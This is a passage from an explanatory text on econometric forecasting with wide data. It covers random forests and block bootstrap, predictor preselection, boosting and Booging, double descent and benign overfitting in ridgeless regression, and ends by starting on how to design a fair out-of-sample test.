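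They measured performance by the annualised Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. The dense portfolio was ahead with fewer candidates and still ahead at 180,000, or 1,000 per month of data, the upper limit of an earlier study that favoured dense models. Beyond that, its performance levelled off while the sparse portfolio's generally kept improving. At 432 million candidates, the Sharpe ratio was 3.59 for the sparse portfolio and 3.53 for the dense one. The sparse portfolio also overtook the dense one at the largest candidate sets when the training window was only 12 or 60 months.

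Afsharhajari and Li call the final advantage modest. By a rough calculation, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.2 over 360 months, much larger than the gap of 0.06. The uncertainty about the gap is smaller if the two portfolios tend to move together. The reversal in all three training windows is better evidence than the size of the gap in any one of them, but the windows overlap and use the same stocks, so they are not independent tests.

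Each strategy combines all 130 characteristics, so the sparse portfolio of 180 strategies can still respond to every one of them. It was therefore also not sparse in the sense most economists have in mind. The most influential characteristic accounted for 1.15% of the sparse portfolio's total sensitivity, compared with 2.17% for the dense portfolio and 0.77% under an equal split. By that measure, the sparse portfolio relied on the characteristics more evenly than the dense one.

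## How do random forests and boosted trees behave with few observations?

Ridge, the lasso and factor regressions all forecast with a weighted sum of columns, so the forecaster has to add a column for any combination of predictors that might matter. A regression tree can find such combinations by itself. It sorts past dates into groups by their predictor values and forecasts the average outcome in today's group.

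### How one tree grows

Growing a tree takes four steps:

1. Start with all the rows. For every predictor and every possible cut point, divide the rows into those above the cut and the rest, and add up the squared errors around the two group averages.
2. Keep the split with the smallest total.
3. Repeat both steps inside each group until the groups reach a minimum size or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The final groups are the leaves.
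4. To forecast, follow the splits with the latest row until it lands in a leaf, and take the average past outcome there.

Suppose GDP grew by 3%, 2% and 3% after three quarters in which long-term interest rates were well above short-term ones, and by −1%, 0% and −1% after three quarters in which they were not. The squared errors around the overall average of 1% add up to 18. Splitting the quarters by the gap between the rates reduces that sum to 1.3, and the tree then forecasts growth of 2.7% after a quarter with a large gap and −0.7% otherwise.

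With 60 quarters and 120 predictors, a tree chooses its first split from up to 7,080 candidates (59 cut points for each predictor), so growing a tree is a form of screening. The risk of choosing a noise predictor increases further down the tree, where each group has fewer observations. Suppose one predictor truly explains a fifth of the variation within a group, the other 119 are noise, and, for simplicity, each predictor has a single cut point near the middle. The useful predictor produces the best split about 80% of the time with 60 observations, 40% with 30 and only 15% with 15. In the group of 15, the best noise split typically removes about 45% of the squared error by chance. A real tree can also choose among 14 cut points per predictor in that group, which gives the noise predictors more chances to produce the best split.

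A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf holds one quarter has no in-sample error. Its forecast is a single past outcome, including its noise. If the target is pure noise, the expected squared error is 2σ², twice that of the historical average. A forecaster who uses a single tree therefore has to prune it by removing splits that reduce the error too little.

### Averaging many trees

Leo Breiman's random forest, introduced in 2001, keeps the deep trees and averages hundreds of them. Two random choices make the trees differ. First, each tree learns from its own bootstrap sample of T rows, drawn with replacement from the original T. With 60 quarters, such a sample contains about 38 different quarters, some more than once. Second, at each split, the algorithm searches only a new random subset of the predictors. The forests in *Yield Curve Prediction with Machine Learning* (2026) are typical,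 with 500 trees and at least five observations in every leaf.

If each tree's forecast has variance v, and the forecasts of any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has a variance of

ρv + (1 − ρ)v/B

Adding more trees shrinks only the second term, just as adding states within an election shrinks only one term. The second term is already tiny with 500 trees, so the forest's variance is about 0.6v if ρ is 0.6 and 0.3v if ρ is 0.3. Resampling rows often doesn't lower ρ enough, because a few dominant predictors can determine the top splits in nearly every sample. The random subsets of predictors sometimes exclude the dominant ones, so the trees have to use others.

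### Resampling rows that depend on each other

Random forests draw the rows for each tree one at a time, which suits independent observations, but neighbouring quarters resemble each other. When a bootstrap sample of 60 quarters leaves one out, it includes at least one adjacent quarter about 87% of the time, so the trees are more alike than their different samples suggest. The overlap also undermines the out-of-bag error, a popular check that tests each tree on the rows missing from its sample. If the target is twelve-month inflation in monthly data, the outcome for a missing month is nearly the same as for the months next to it, and the tree has usually trained on at least one of them.

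One remedy is to resample blocks of consecutive rows. The procedure in *The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand* (2025) lists all T − L + 1 overlapping blocks of length L, draws enough of them with replacement to cover T rows, joins them, and trims the result to length T. With 60 quarters and two-year blocks, it makes eight draws from 53 blocks. The trees are then trained on different sets of episodes, but 60 quarters contain only seven or eight separate two-year episodes.

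Zhang, Lu and Zheng (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data*, argue that even resampling in blocks disrupts long-lasting dependence. Skipping the resampling would preserve it, but the trees would then be highly correlated. They instead keep every row in every tree and give the rows random weights with an average of 1, drawn separately for each tree. The weights affect both the choice of splits and the leaf averages. This method beat the other forests they tried in simulations and had the lowest error on daily COVID-19 cases in the United Kingdom.

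It is less clear how much this matters for economic forecasts. Each row includes its own lagged predictors, so drawing single rows keeps each outcome with the past values that help to predict it. A survey, *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), routinely uses blocks. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's current GDP growth, keeps the ordinary bootstrap for simplicity and leaves open whether blocks would be worth the extra effort.

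### Useful predictors among many useless ones

The random subsets have a cost when most predictors are useless. Suppose that 3 of 120 predictors matter. If each split considers m candidates, the chance that at least one of the three is among them is

1 − (120 − m)(119 − m)(118 − m)/(120 × 119 × 118)

Software packages differ in their default m, so the same data can give quite different forests:

| Default rule | Candidates per split | Chance that a useful predictor is among them |
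|---|---|---|
| All predictors (scikit-learn in Python) | 120 | 100% |
| One third (randomForest in R) | 40 | 71% |
| Square root, rounded down (ranger in R) | 10 | 23% |

If only three of 1,000 predictors matter, a random forest that considers one-third of the predictors at each split has about a 70% chance of including at least one useful predictor. If it considers only the square root of the number of predictors, the chance falls to 9%. To be chosen, a useful predictor must then split a small group of rows better than dozens of noise predictors do.

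This dilution is less severe in macroeconomic data than the example suggests, because many series measure the same movement. If 20 of the 120 series carry the useful information, even a random draw of 10 candidates includes at least one of them 85% of the time.

### Selecting predictors before growing the forest

A forecaster can raise these odds by discarding the weakest predictors first. In *Targeting predictors in random forest regression*, Borup, Christensen and colleagues (2020) show how this affects the probability that a split uses a useful predictor. That probability is at most the chance that a useful predictor is among the candidates, which is the figure in the table. It is at least the chance that sampling error distorts no predictor's measured gain by more than half the true gain of the best useful candidate. This lower limit falls as the number of useless predictors grows, because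 a large distortion somewhere becomes more likely. Discarding useless predictors therefore raises the lower limit, while raising m does little to help.

In short samples, the probability that a split uses a useful predictor can be far below the upper limit. Borup and colleagues simulated single splits, 10,000 times for each setting, with every predictor as a candidate. They conclude that with 100 observations and predictors that explain at most 10% of the variance, as is typical for asset returns, a split would use a useful predictor only about half the time if one predictor in twenty were useful. Relationships that go up and down repeatedly are even harder to detect. In the most extreme case, with eight predictors, the tree split on the useful one less than 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

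They then forecast US data with and without a first step in which the lasso selected a fixed number of predictors. The macroeconomic forecasts used 100 FRED-MD series and ran from 1985 to 2018. Here is the MSFE of the forest with preselected predictors, relative to that of an ordinary forest:

| Predictors kept, out of 100 | Employment, 1 month | Employment, 12 months | Industrial production, 1 month | Industrial production, 12 months |
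|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

Preselecting predictors improved forecasts a good deal twelve months ahead but hardly at all one month ahead. Keeping only five predictors raised the error for industrial production by 10% one month ahead, and by 32% in recessions. Forecasts of stock returns also got worse at every horizon when the lasso kept only two of 14 predictors. With so few predictors, each tree improves but the trees become nearly identical, so averaging them helps little. Borup and colleagues recommend keeping the best 10–30% of predictors.

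That range comes from the same forecasts used to judge the method, so it is more a reasonable starting point than a tested rule. The ratios compare one forest with another, so they do not show whether either beat an autoregression. The lasso might also discard a predictor that matters only nonlinearly, the kind a forest is good at using. When Borup and colleagues added squares and cubes of the predictors to the selection step, the main conclusions held and the one-month forecasts improved slightly.

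### Why a forest can fit its sample closely and still forecast well

Forests usually fit their own sample far better than they forecast, which for most methods would be a warning sign. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, explains why it often does no harm here. ("Bagging" is short for bootstrap aggregating, the averaging of models fitted to resampled rows.)

His argument depends on trees being greedy, meaning that each split is the best one available at the time and later splits never change it. Suppose that the first few splits find all the predictable structure, so that only noise remains within each group. A deep tree keeps splitting anyway, so its forecast for a new date is a more or less arbitrary past outcome from the right group. Another tree, grown on different rows and candidate predictors, forecasts a different outcome from the same group. The average over hundreds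 of trees is then close to the group average, which is the best possible forecast. The forest therefore forecasts as if each tree had been pruned after those first few splits.

This averaging doesn't happen in-sample. Each quarter appears in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, and a fully grown tree reproduces the outcome of every quarter in its sample. If the target is pure noise, the forest's fitted value is therefore about 63% of the way from the average outcome to the actual one. The remaining error is 37% of that distance, so the in-sample R² is about 1 − 0.37², or 0.86, even though there is nothing to learn. Goulet Coulombe's data on forest fires come close to this case. The random forest had an R² of 0.81 in-sample and −0.11 out of sample, where no other method did better than 0.01.

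Goulet Coulombe tested the argument on simulated data with 400 observations and a handful of predictors. As the trees got deeper, a single tree's accuracy eventually fell, but the forest's did not. The forest's accuracy moved in parallel with that of an ideal forest in which every tree was trained on a completely new sample.

He also used 20 other data sets. Six of them are quarterly US macroeconomic tables with 212 rows and about 600 predictors, which makes them good examples of wide data. He trained the models on the first 70% of the quarters and tested them on the rest, up to 2014.

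| Target | Forest, in-sample R² | Forest, out-of-sample R² | Single pruned tree, out-of-sample R² | Autoregression, out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| GDP growth, 2 quarters | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Change in unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Change in unemployment, 2 quarters | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
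| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Inflation, 2 quarters | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The forest beat the autoregression in five of the six cases, even though it fit the training data very closely. For unemployment one quarter ahead, a regression on factors and past values did better than the forest, with an R² of 0.71.

The argument does not carry over to models that estimate all their coefficients together. In least squares, useless predictors also make the coefficients of the useful ones less accurate, and averaging many such regressions only partly corrects this. The lasso also re-estimates its coefficients as the penalty falls, and a neural network adjusts all its parameters at once, so both still need tuning.

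The argument also doesn't guarantee that the first splits are right. It assumes that the trees differ enough for the noise to average out, and trees grown from the same 60 quarters may not. Zhou and Mentch (2021) found in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* that growing trees to full depth hurts accuracy when the signal is weak. In simulations with 100 observations and 10 predictors, error rose with depth when the predictors explained about 5% or 12% of the outcome's variance, and fell with depth when they explained 30% or more. The pattern was similar but noisier with 100 observations and 1,000 predictors.

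The two sets of results are compatible because the predictors in Goulet Coulombe's simulations explained at least half of the variance. A forecaster can probably leave the trees deep for unemployment, but should keep them shallow for stock returns, where predictors explain very little. Borup and colleagues limited their trees to three levels of splits.

### Boosting and the problem of when to stop

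Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another. It starts with the historical average as the forecast for every date. The forecaster then fits a small tree to the residuals, the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the forecast. This fraction is called the learning rate and is typically 0.05 or 0.1. She then computes new residuals and repeats the process.

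Suppose outcomes in one group of quarters are 2 points above average and a boosted model has a learning rate of 0.1. The first tree raises the forecast for that group by 0.2 and the second by 0.18. If the trees keep finding the same split, 35% of the gap is left after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. The unexplained part of a strong pattern therefore shrinks quickly, and later trees increasingly fit noise. Adding rounds makes a boosted model more complex until it reproduces the sample exactly, whereas adding trees to a random forest only increases the averaging.

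Limiting the number of boosting rounds is therefore the main safeguard against overfitting. The usual method is early stopping, in which the forecaster sets aside some observations and stops adding trees when the error on them no longer falls. With 60 quarters of data, setting aside a fifth means judging the error on only 12. Even if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average of 12 squared errors has a standard error of about 40% of its value (√(2/12)). Comparing two stopping points on the same quarters is more precise, because their errors move together. But the forecaster can still learn little from 12 calm quarters about how many rounds would work best in a recession, and the model cannot train on those quarters.

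Some forecasters avoid the problem by fixing cautious settings in advance. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) trains boosted trees on only 59 observations at a time, using 100 rounds, a learning rate of 0.05, at most two levels of splits and at least five observations per leaf.

Goulet Coulombe's solution is to treat boosting like a forest. He runs boosting far past the sensible stopping point on 100 random subsamples, leaves out some predictors at random each time, adds noisy copies of the predictors, and averages the results. He calls this Booging. Here are the out-of-sample R² values for the six macroeconomic tables:

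| Target | Boosting, tuned | Boosting, overfitted | Booging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| GDP growth, 2 quarters | 0.15 | −0.56 | 0.18 |
| Change in unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Change in unemployment, 2 quarters | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Inflation, 2 quarters | 0.15 | −0.26 | 0.27 |

Booging beat tuned boosting in all six tests, though only the last difference was statistically significant. The tests share the same quarters, so they are not independent. In theory, Booging works less well than a forest because later rounds of boosting can undo earlier ones, which weakens the protection that greedy splitting gives a tree.

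*Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) notes that boosting usually outperforms forests but has more settings to tune. On these short samples, a forest with default settings did about as well as tuned boosting. The forest was clearly better for inflation and worse for unemployment two quarters ahead.

### Forests cannot forecast beyond the past

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) show in *Why do Random Forests Work?* that a forest's forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes. In a single tree, the past dates in the same leaf as today split the weight equally, and all other dates get zero. The forest averages these weights over its trees. The averaged weights are never negative and add up to one, so the forecast cannot fall outside the range of outcomes in the sample. If unemployment has never risen by more than one point in a quarter, a forest cannot forecast a rise of two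 points, whatever the predictors' values. A forest trained on the level of GDP, which grows over time, would nearly always forecast too low, so forecasters train it on growth rates instead.

The limit can be useful. Goulet Coulombe used the forest's forecasts in place of extreme ones from the other methods he compared, because the forest cannot produce such extreme values.

Step-shaped forecasts also make poor use of short samples when the true relationship is a straight line. If a predictor's values are spread evenly over a range, cutting the range into four equal parts captures about 94% of the variance from a linear effect. Doing this for three predictors takes 64 leaves, which is more than the number of observations in a sample of 60 quarters, while a linear regression needs only three coefficients and a constant.

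### A linear regression inside the trees

Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, addresses both problems by putting a small regression in each leaf instead of an average. The forecaster makes two lists. A short one, X, contains the predictors for the regression, such as the last two values of the target and two factors. A long one, S, contains everything the trees may split on, which can be hundreds of series and the date itself. The model is

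y(t+h) = β₀(t) + β₁(t)x₁(t) + β₂(t)x₂(t) + … + ε(t+h)

where the coefficients at date t depend on the values in S at that date. For each possible split, the algorithm runs a ridge regression on either side and adds up the errors and penalties, and it keeps the split with the lowest total. A leaf may also borrow quarters just before and after its own, with lower weights, so that the coefficients do not jump around. Each tree learns from random two-year blocks. Averaging over the trees gives coefficients for today, and the forecast can go beyond past outcomes if today's X is unusual enough.

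He calls this the Macroeconomic Random Forest. In simulations with 150 or 300 observations, it did about as well as the correct model when the data followed a simple switching rule between two regimes. It did better than the alternatives at most horizons when the rule also changed halfway through the sample. When the data followed a plain autoregression, an autoregression forecast best. In that case, the new forest's root mean squared error (the square root of the MSFE) was typically less than 10% above that of a forecaster who knew the true coefficients, while an ordinary forest struggled. The new forest's advantage depends on a sensible choice of X. With two columns of random noise in the regression, it was no better than an ordinary forest.

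Goulet Coulombe then forecast five US series from 2003 to 2014 with FRED-QD. For the change in unemployment, the version with factors cut the root mean squared error by 25% to 30% relative to an autoregression, which means the mean squared error fell by about half. Its one-quarter-ahead forecasts matched the steep rise of 2008 almost exactly, which would have been close to impossible for an ordinary forest. But part of the gain came from better inputs, since adding compressed summaries of each series' recent past to the usual factors reduced an ordinary forest's error by about 15%. The test covers just 48 quarters and one deep recession, so the success in 2008 weighs heavily in the result.

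For inflation, the ordinary forest with those summaries was the best model, with errors 12% to 15% lower than the autoregression's. This may be because inflation's dependence on its past values, as estimated by the Macroeconomic Random Forest, had fallen almost to zero by the test period, so a regression on those values could do little to improve the forecasts.

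## Can error fall again when parameters far exceed observations?

A random forest can fit its sample closely and still forecast well because it averages many trees. A linear regression with far more predictors than observations can sometimes do the same without averaging if the forecaster uses ridgeless regression, which chooses the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Suppose a single observation has an outcome of 5 and two predictors with values 1 and 2. Coefficients of 5 and 0 fit it exactly, and so do 0 and 2.5, but ridgeless regression chooses 1 and 2 because their squares add up to 5, the smallest sum of any exact fit.

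Ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm least-squares solution as its penalty goes to zero, which is why that solution is called "ridgeless". Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, also approaches it if it starts from coefficients of zero. Much of the interest in this topic comes from neural networks, which often predict well even after fitting noisy data exactly.

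### Double descent

In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its out-of-sample error first falls, then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit every observation, and then falls again. In a linear regression this threshold is at N = T.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, work out the curve for large samples. In the simplest case, the predictors are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Write g for N/T and ‖β‖² for the sum of the squared true coefficients, which here equals the variance that the predictors explain. For g above 1, the two avoidable parts of the error are

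bias² = ‖β‖² × (1 − 1/g)

variance = σ²/(g − 1)

The bias arises because T observations carry information about only T of the N directions in which the coefficient vector could point. Ridgeless regression sets the vector's components in the other directions to zero. On average, the T directions contain a share T/N, or 1/g, of the squared length of the true coefficient vector, and the estimate misses the rest.

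The variance falls with g because the weights on past outcomes shrink. A ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, and the weights depend on how similar today's predictors are to those of each past date. Similarity is the same sum of products as in the T by T table for principal components. A date's similarity to itself is about N, while its similarity to another date is of the order of √N, because the N products are unrelated and largely cancel out. Each past outcome therefore gets a weight of about √N/N, or 1/√N, and the T outcomes together add a noise variance of about T × σ²/N, which is σ²/g. With 60 quarters and 60,000 predictors, a typical weight is 0.004, so the model forecasts almost exactly the mean even though it reproduces all 60 past outcomes exactly.

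Here is the total error, including the unavoidable σ², in multiples of σ²:

| N/T | Predictors explain nothing | Predictors explain half of the variance | Predictors explain 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 4.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Forecasting the mean | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

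In the first column there is nothing to learn, yet the error falls from 11 to 1.001 as the model grows. This second descent is a return to forecasting nothing, so a falling curve does not prove that a model has learned anything. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found this pattern in US stock returns, where the ridgeless error fell towards that of the historical average without getting below it. (They print the bias factor upside down, as g/(g − 1), but their argument concerns the case where the true coefficients are zero, so the bias is zero either way.)

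In this simple case, ridgeless regression forecasts worse than the mean at every g above 1 if the predictors explain half of the variance or less. If they explain 80%, it beats the mean once g exceeds 1.33 and does best at g = 2, but its error there is still twice that of least squares with N = T/2. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty beats ridgeless regression at every g.

The table assumes that the predictors contain the same total information however many there are. In practice, a larger set of predictors may include information that a smaller one lacks. Hastie and colleagues show that if the omitted predictors matter enough, error can be lowest when N exceeds T. This can also happen when the predictors share a few factors, as economic series do.

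### When an exact fit is harmless

Benign overfitting, a stronger property than double descent, means that a model fits the sample exactly, noise included, and its forecast error still approaches σ², the lowest possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that for this to happen, the predictors need a few strong directions that carry the signal and a very large number of weak directions of similar size that can absorb the noise.

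To state this exactly, let v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on be the true variances of the principal components, from largest to smallest. Two quantities measure how spread out the variance is after the first k components:

r(k) = (sum of the remaining v) / (largest remaining v)

R(k) = (sum of the remaining v)² / (sum of the remaining v²)

If 1,000 components remain and all have the same variance, both equal 1,000. If one of them dominates, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least b × T, where b is a constant. It marks the end of the strong directions and the start of the weak ones, or the tail. Overfitting is benign if three ratios approach zero as T grows:

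- r(0)/T, so the total variance is not too large relative to the strongest component
- k*/T, so there are few strong directions
- T/R(k*), so the tail is much longer than the sample and fairly flat

The last two ratios determine how much error comes from fitting the noise, which is σ² × (k*/T + T/R(k*)) up to a constant factor. The conditions on these two ratios are necessary as well as sufficient. The necessary condition on the first ratio is slightly weaker, with r(0)/(T × ln(1 + r(0))) in place of r(0)/T.

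A long flat tail helps because it acts as a ridge penalty. The weak components in the tail add almost nothing to the similarity between two different dates, because their products nearly cancel out, but they add roughly the sum of the tail variances to each date's similarity with itself. Ridge regression does the same to the similarity table: it adds λ to each date's similarity with itself and leaves the other entries alone. Ridgeless regression on such data therefore behaves like ridge regression on the strong directions, with λ equal to the total variance of the tail.

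The earlier one-factor example shows how long the tail has to be. Every series has a loading of 0.5 and the noise variance is 1. Suppose T = 60 and the tail starts after the factor.

| | N = 120 | N = 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r(0)/T | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| k*/T | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| T/R(k*) | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Sums of squares of the noise components in the sample | 10 to 350 | 10,400 to 13,800 |

With 120 series, the noise components are very uneven in size. Ridgeless regression divides by each component's size, so the smallest ones greatly amplify the noise. With 12,000 series, the components are nearly equal, and together they act like a ridge penalty of about 12,000. The factor's sum of squares is about 180,000, so this penalty shrinks its coefficient by only about 6%. Adding more series would not reduce that shrinkage, because the factor's sum of squares and the penalty grow together. Only more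 observations would reduce it, which is why r(0) has to be small relative to T.

Bartlett and colleagues also found that benign overfitting is rare when the variances follow one fixed infinite sequence and only T grows. For example, if v falls roughly like a power of 1/k, the power must be exactly 1, with a further logarithmic decline. Benign overfitting occurs much more easily when the number of predictors is finite but grows faster than T. The variances of the strong components can then fall very quickly, as long as every direction also has a little independent noise.

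In such data, the usual advice to choose a positive penalty can fail. In a factor model studied by Hastie and colleagues, error keeps falling as N grows, and the best ridge penalty goes to zero when there are very many predictors. The tail already shrinks the coefficients, so any further penalty only adds bias.

Bartlett and colleagues assume independent observations. *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Models with Over-Parameterization* (2022), by Nakakita and Imaizumi, extends the theory to dependent observations. If all the components have the same pattern of persistence, a single transformation of the rows can remove it. Applying that transformation to both the predictors and the target leaves the set of exact fits unchanged, so the smallest exact fit also stays the same. The original conditions then apply, though persistence makes the variance larger. If the patterns differ, the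 theory still requires them to be similar. This rules out data in which some components are nearly random walks and others have no persistence, as is the case in many economic tables before transformation. Carriero and colleagues argue that the standard FRED transformations are enough to meet the condition.

### Are economic datasets wide enough?

Carriero and colleagues also prove that if the predictors follow a factor model, the conditions on r(0) and k* hold as N grows faster than T. The condition on the tail holds if the series-specific variances are not too unequal. Correlation between the series-specific movements makes that condition harder to meet because it concentrates variance in fewer directions.

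Real datasets are too small for this to help directly. A ten-year window of FRED-QD has 40 quarters and about 240 series, so T/R(k*) would be about 0.17 even if the tail were flat. With 122 monthly series and 399 months, it would be above 3, and the model could not fit the data exactly. The researchers' estimates, which allow for an uneven tail, also put both datasets far from the required range.

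They therefore made the table wider with synthetic copies of the data:

1. Estimate a few factors from the real series by principal components.
2. Split each series into the part that the factors explain and the series-specific remainder.
3. Create a copy of each series that keeps the factor part and replaces the remainder with random normal numbers of the same variance.
4. Repeat step 3 as often as needed, and put all the copies next to the real data.

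They took 122 FRED-MD series from January 1959 to September 2025, trained on the first 399 months and tested on the last 399. The targets were consumer price inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment. They began with an AR(1), added the principal components one at a time, and then added copies in blocks of 122 columns. The third copy took the model past 399 parameters, the number of training months. For all four targets, the error rose sharply near this threshold, then fell and levelled off. The curve had the same shape with quarterly data, using 132 quarters on each side of the split. Because the monthly model crossed the threshold only through artificial columns, the curve shows that double descent can occur with macroeconomic data but doesn't show that the extra columns contained new information.

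### What the copies amount to

The researchers prove that as the number of copies grows, the forecast approaches kernel ridge regression. A kernel measures how similar two observations are. Here, two months are similar if their factor values are large in the same direction, as in two recessions, even if they are many years apart. The penalty equals the sum of the series-specific variances. A forecaster can calculate this limit directly, without generating the copies.

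The formula is linear in the factors, so it is simply ridge regression on the estimated factors. In the earlier example with N = 120, T = 60 and factors of strength 30 and 5, the penalty comes to about 116. If the forecaster keeps both factors, their weights are

1,984/(1,984 + 116) = 0.94 and 504/(504 + 116) = 0.81

and every other component gets zero, as in an ordinary factor regression. The new method therefore differs from the usual one mainly by shrinking the factors somewhat, and the weaker ones more.

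Carriero and colleagues compared the two methods on nearly all the FRED-MD and FRED-QD series, with rolling windows of 120 months or 40 quarters and forecasts from 1969 to 2025. Both methods used the same factors and the target's last value. The last column shows the new method's significant wins as a share of all series, including those on which it lost.

| Data and horizon | Series on which the factor kernel won | Share of wins that were significant | Significant wins, share of all series |
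|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1 month | 92% | 34% | 31% |
| Monthly, 6 months | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| Monthly, 12 months | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter | 96% | 9% | 9% |
| Quarterly, 8 quarters | 96% | 30% | 29% |

The gains are widespread but small. One month ahead, the average root mean squared error was 1% lower, or about 2% in MSFE. The quarterly gains were larger, at about 10% in MSFE one quarter ahead and 6% at longer horizons. Shrinkage would produce this difference. Estimating eight factor coefficients and one for the last value by least squares adds about 30% to the squared error with 40 quarters but only 8% with 120 months, so shrinkage can reduce the error more in the shorter sample.

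The high win rates are less impressive than they look, because many of the series move together and the benchmark was only an unpenalized factor regression. Boot and Keijsers had already found that ridge regression beats such regressions on most FRED-MD series. The theory behind the method predicts the largest gains for targets that depend mainly on the strongest factors, but that relationship was weak. The best predictor of a gain was the target's persistence. The advantage held up over time, with one-month-ahead win rates of 91%, 94% and 89% in three successive periods.

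Carriero and colleagues conclude that when benign overfitting works, it's because the extra parameters implicitly build a good measure of similarity, not because extra parameters are desirable in themselves. Their method supports this, since it achieves its gains without the extra parameters.

### Adding noise on purpose

Liao and colleagues add columns of random normal numbers, which contain no information, to the table of predictors. They fit a ridgeless regression to the whole table and forecast using only the coefficients on the real series. They repeat this with fresh random numbers, 50 times in their applications, and average the forecasts.

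The random columns have the same effect as the long flat tail. Adding M of them raises each date's similarity to itself by about M and hardly changes its similarity to other dates, so the method resembles ridge regression on the real series with λ = M. Unlike the synthetic copies, it does not require estimating the factors or choosing how many there are, so weak factors are not lost at that step.

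| Method | What makes two dates similar | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | All the real series | Chosen by the forecaster |
| Synthetic copies, in the limit | The estimated factors only | Sum of the series-specific variances |
| Pure-noise columns | All the real series | About the number of noise columns, but random |

The randomness makes a small difference. With 424 noise columns and 120 months, the penalty ranges from roughly 90 in some directions to 1,000 in others. Liao and colleagues prove that such a penalty shrinks the real coefficients less, on average, than a constant penalty of the same average size. But a forecaster using ridge regression could choose a lower penalty. In their simulations with 100 observations, the noise method's error was 0.4% to 3% below that of ridge regression tuned by cross-validation. The larger gains came when the factors differed in strength.

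The gains on real data were much larger:

| Target | Real predictors | Total columns | Noise method | Ridge | Lasso | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly change in US inflation | 102 | 526 | 0.982 | 1.102 | 1.103 | 1.122 |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 396 | 0.940 | 1.193 | 1.262 | 1.073 |

These are mean squared errors. The inflation forecasts used rolling windows of 120 months, so an unpenalized regression on the 102 real series alone was close to its worst point. For economic growth, the error was 20.24 with the 60 real predictors and no noise columns.

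The noise columns themselves probably do not explain the 11% advantage over ridge for inflation. The researchers set the number of columns using an initial stretch of data in time order, but tuned ridge by five-fold cross-validation, which can work poorly when observations depend on one another, so part of the gap may come from better tuning. As a rough guide, their theory puts the best total number of columns at the order of (T × N₀)^(2/3), where N₀ is the number of real predictors. For inflation this is about 530, almost exactly the number they chose.

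They also applied the method to the US equity premium, the return on stocks above a safe interest rate. In annual data, with 20 years per window and 15 predictors, the procedure chose 1,000 columns in total. If the predictors are standardized, this shrinks the least squares coefficient on a direction of average size to about 2% of its value. The out-of-sample R² was 1.8%, while ridge and the lasso both did much worse than the benchmark. The 1,000-column model did best here because its forecasts stayed very close to a constant.

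Forecasters cannot get the same effect by adding more lags of the target. Liao and colleagues prove that, for a series of T values, the ridgeless forecast from p lags is identical to the one from T − p lags. Each extra lag adds a column to the regression table but removes a row from the start of the sample. With 100 months of data, a model with 99 lags gives the same forecast as a model with one, and every model with more than 50 lags repeats the forecast of a smaller model.

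## How is a fair out-of-sample test built?

Liao and colleagues probably owed part of their lead over ridge to the way they tuned the two methods, so the design of a test can decide which method wins. A test is fair if the forecaster could have made every forecast in it at the time, with the data that then existed. The full procedure is:

1. Choose the first forecast date. It has to leave enough earlier rows to fit the model and enough later ones to judge it. With the 269 quarters of FRED-QD, a first forecast after 120 quarters leaves 149 to test on.
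2. Load the data that agencies had published by that date.
3. Transform and standardize the series, extract components and select predictors, using only the rows in the training window.
4. Choose the tuning parameters, again inside the window.
5. Fit the model to the rows whose outcomes are already known.
6. Apply it to the latest row to forecast h periods ahead, and save the forecast to compare with the outcome.
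7. Move forward one period and repeat from step 2.

Many errors come from running steps 3 and 4 once on the whole dataset, which is quicker and needs less code.

### Where the training outcomes must stop

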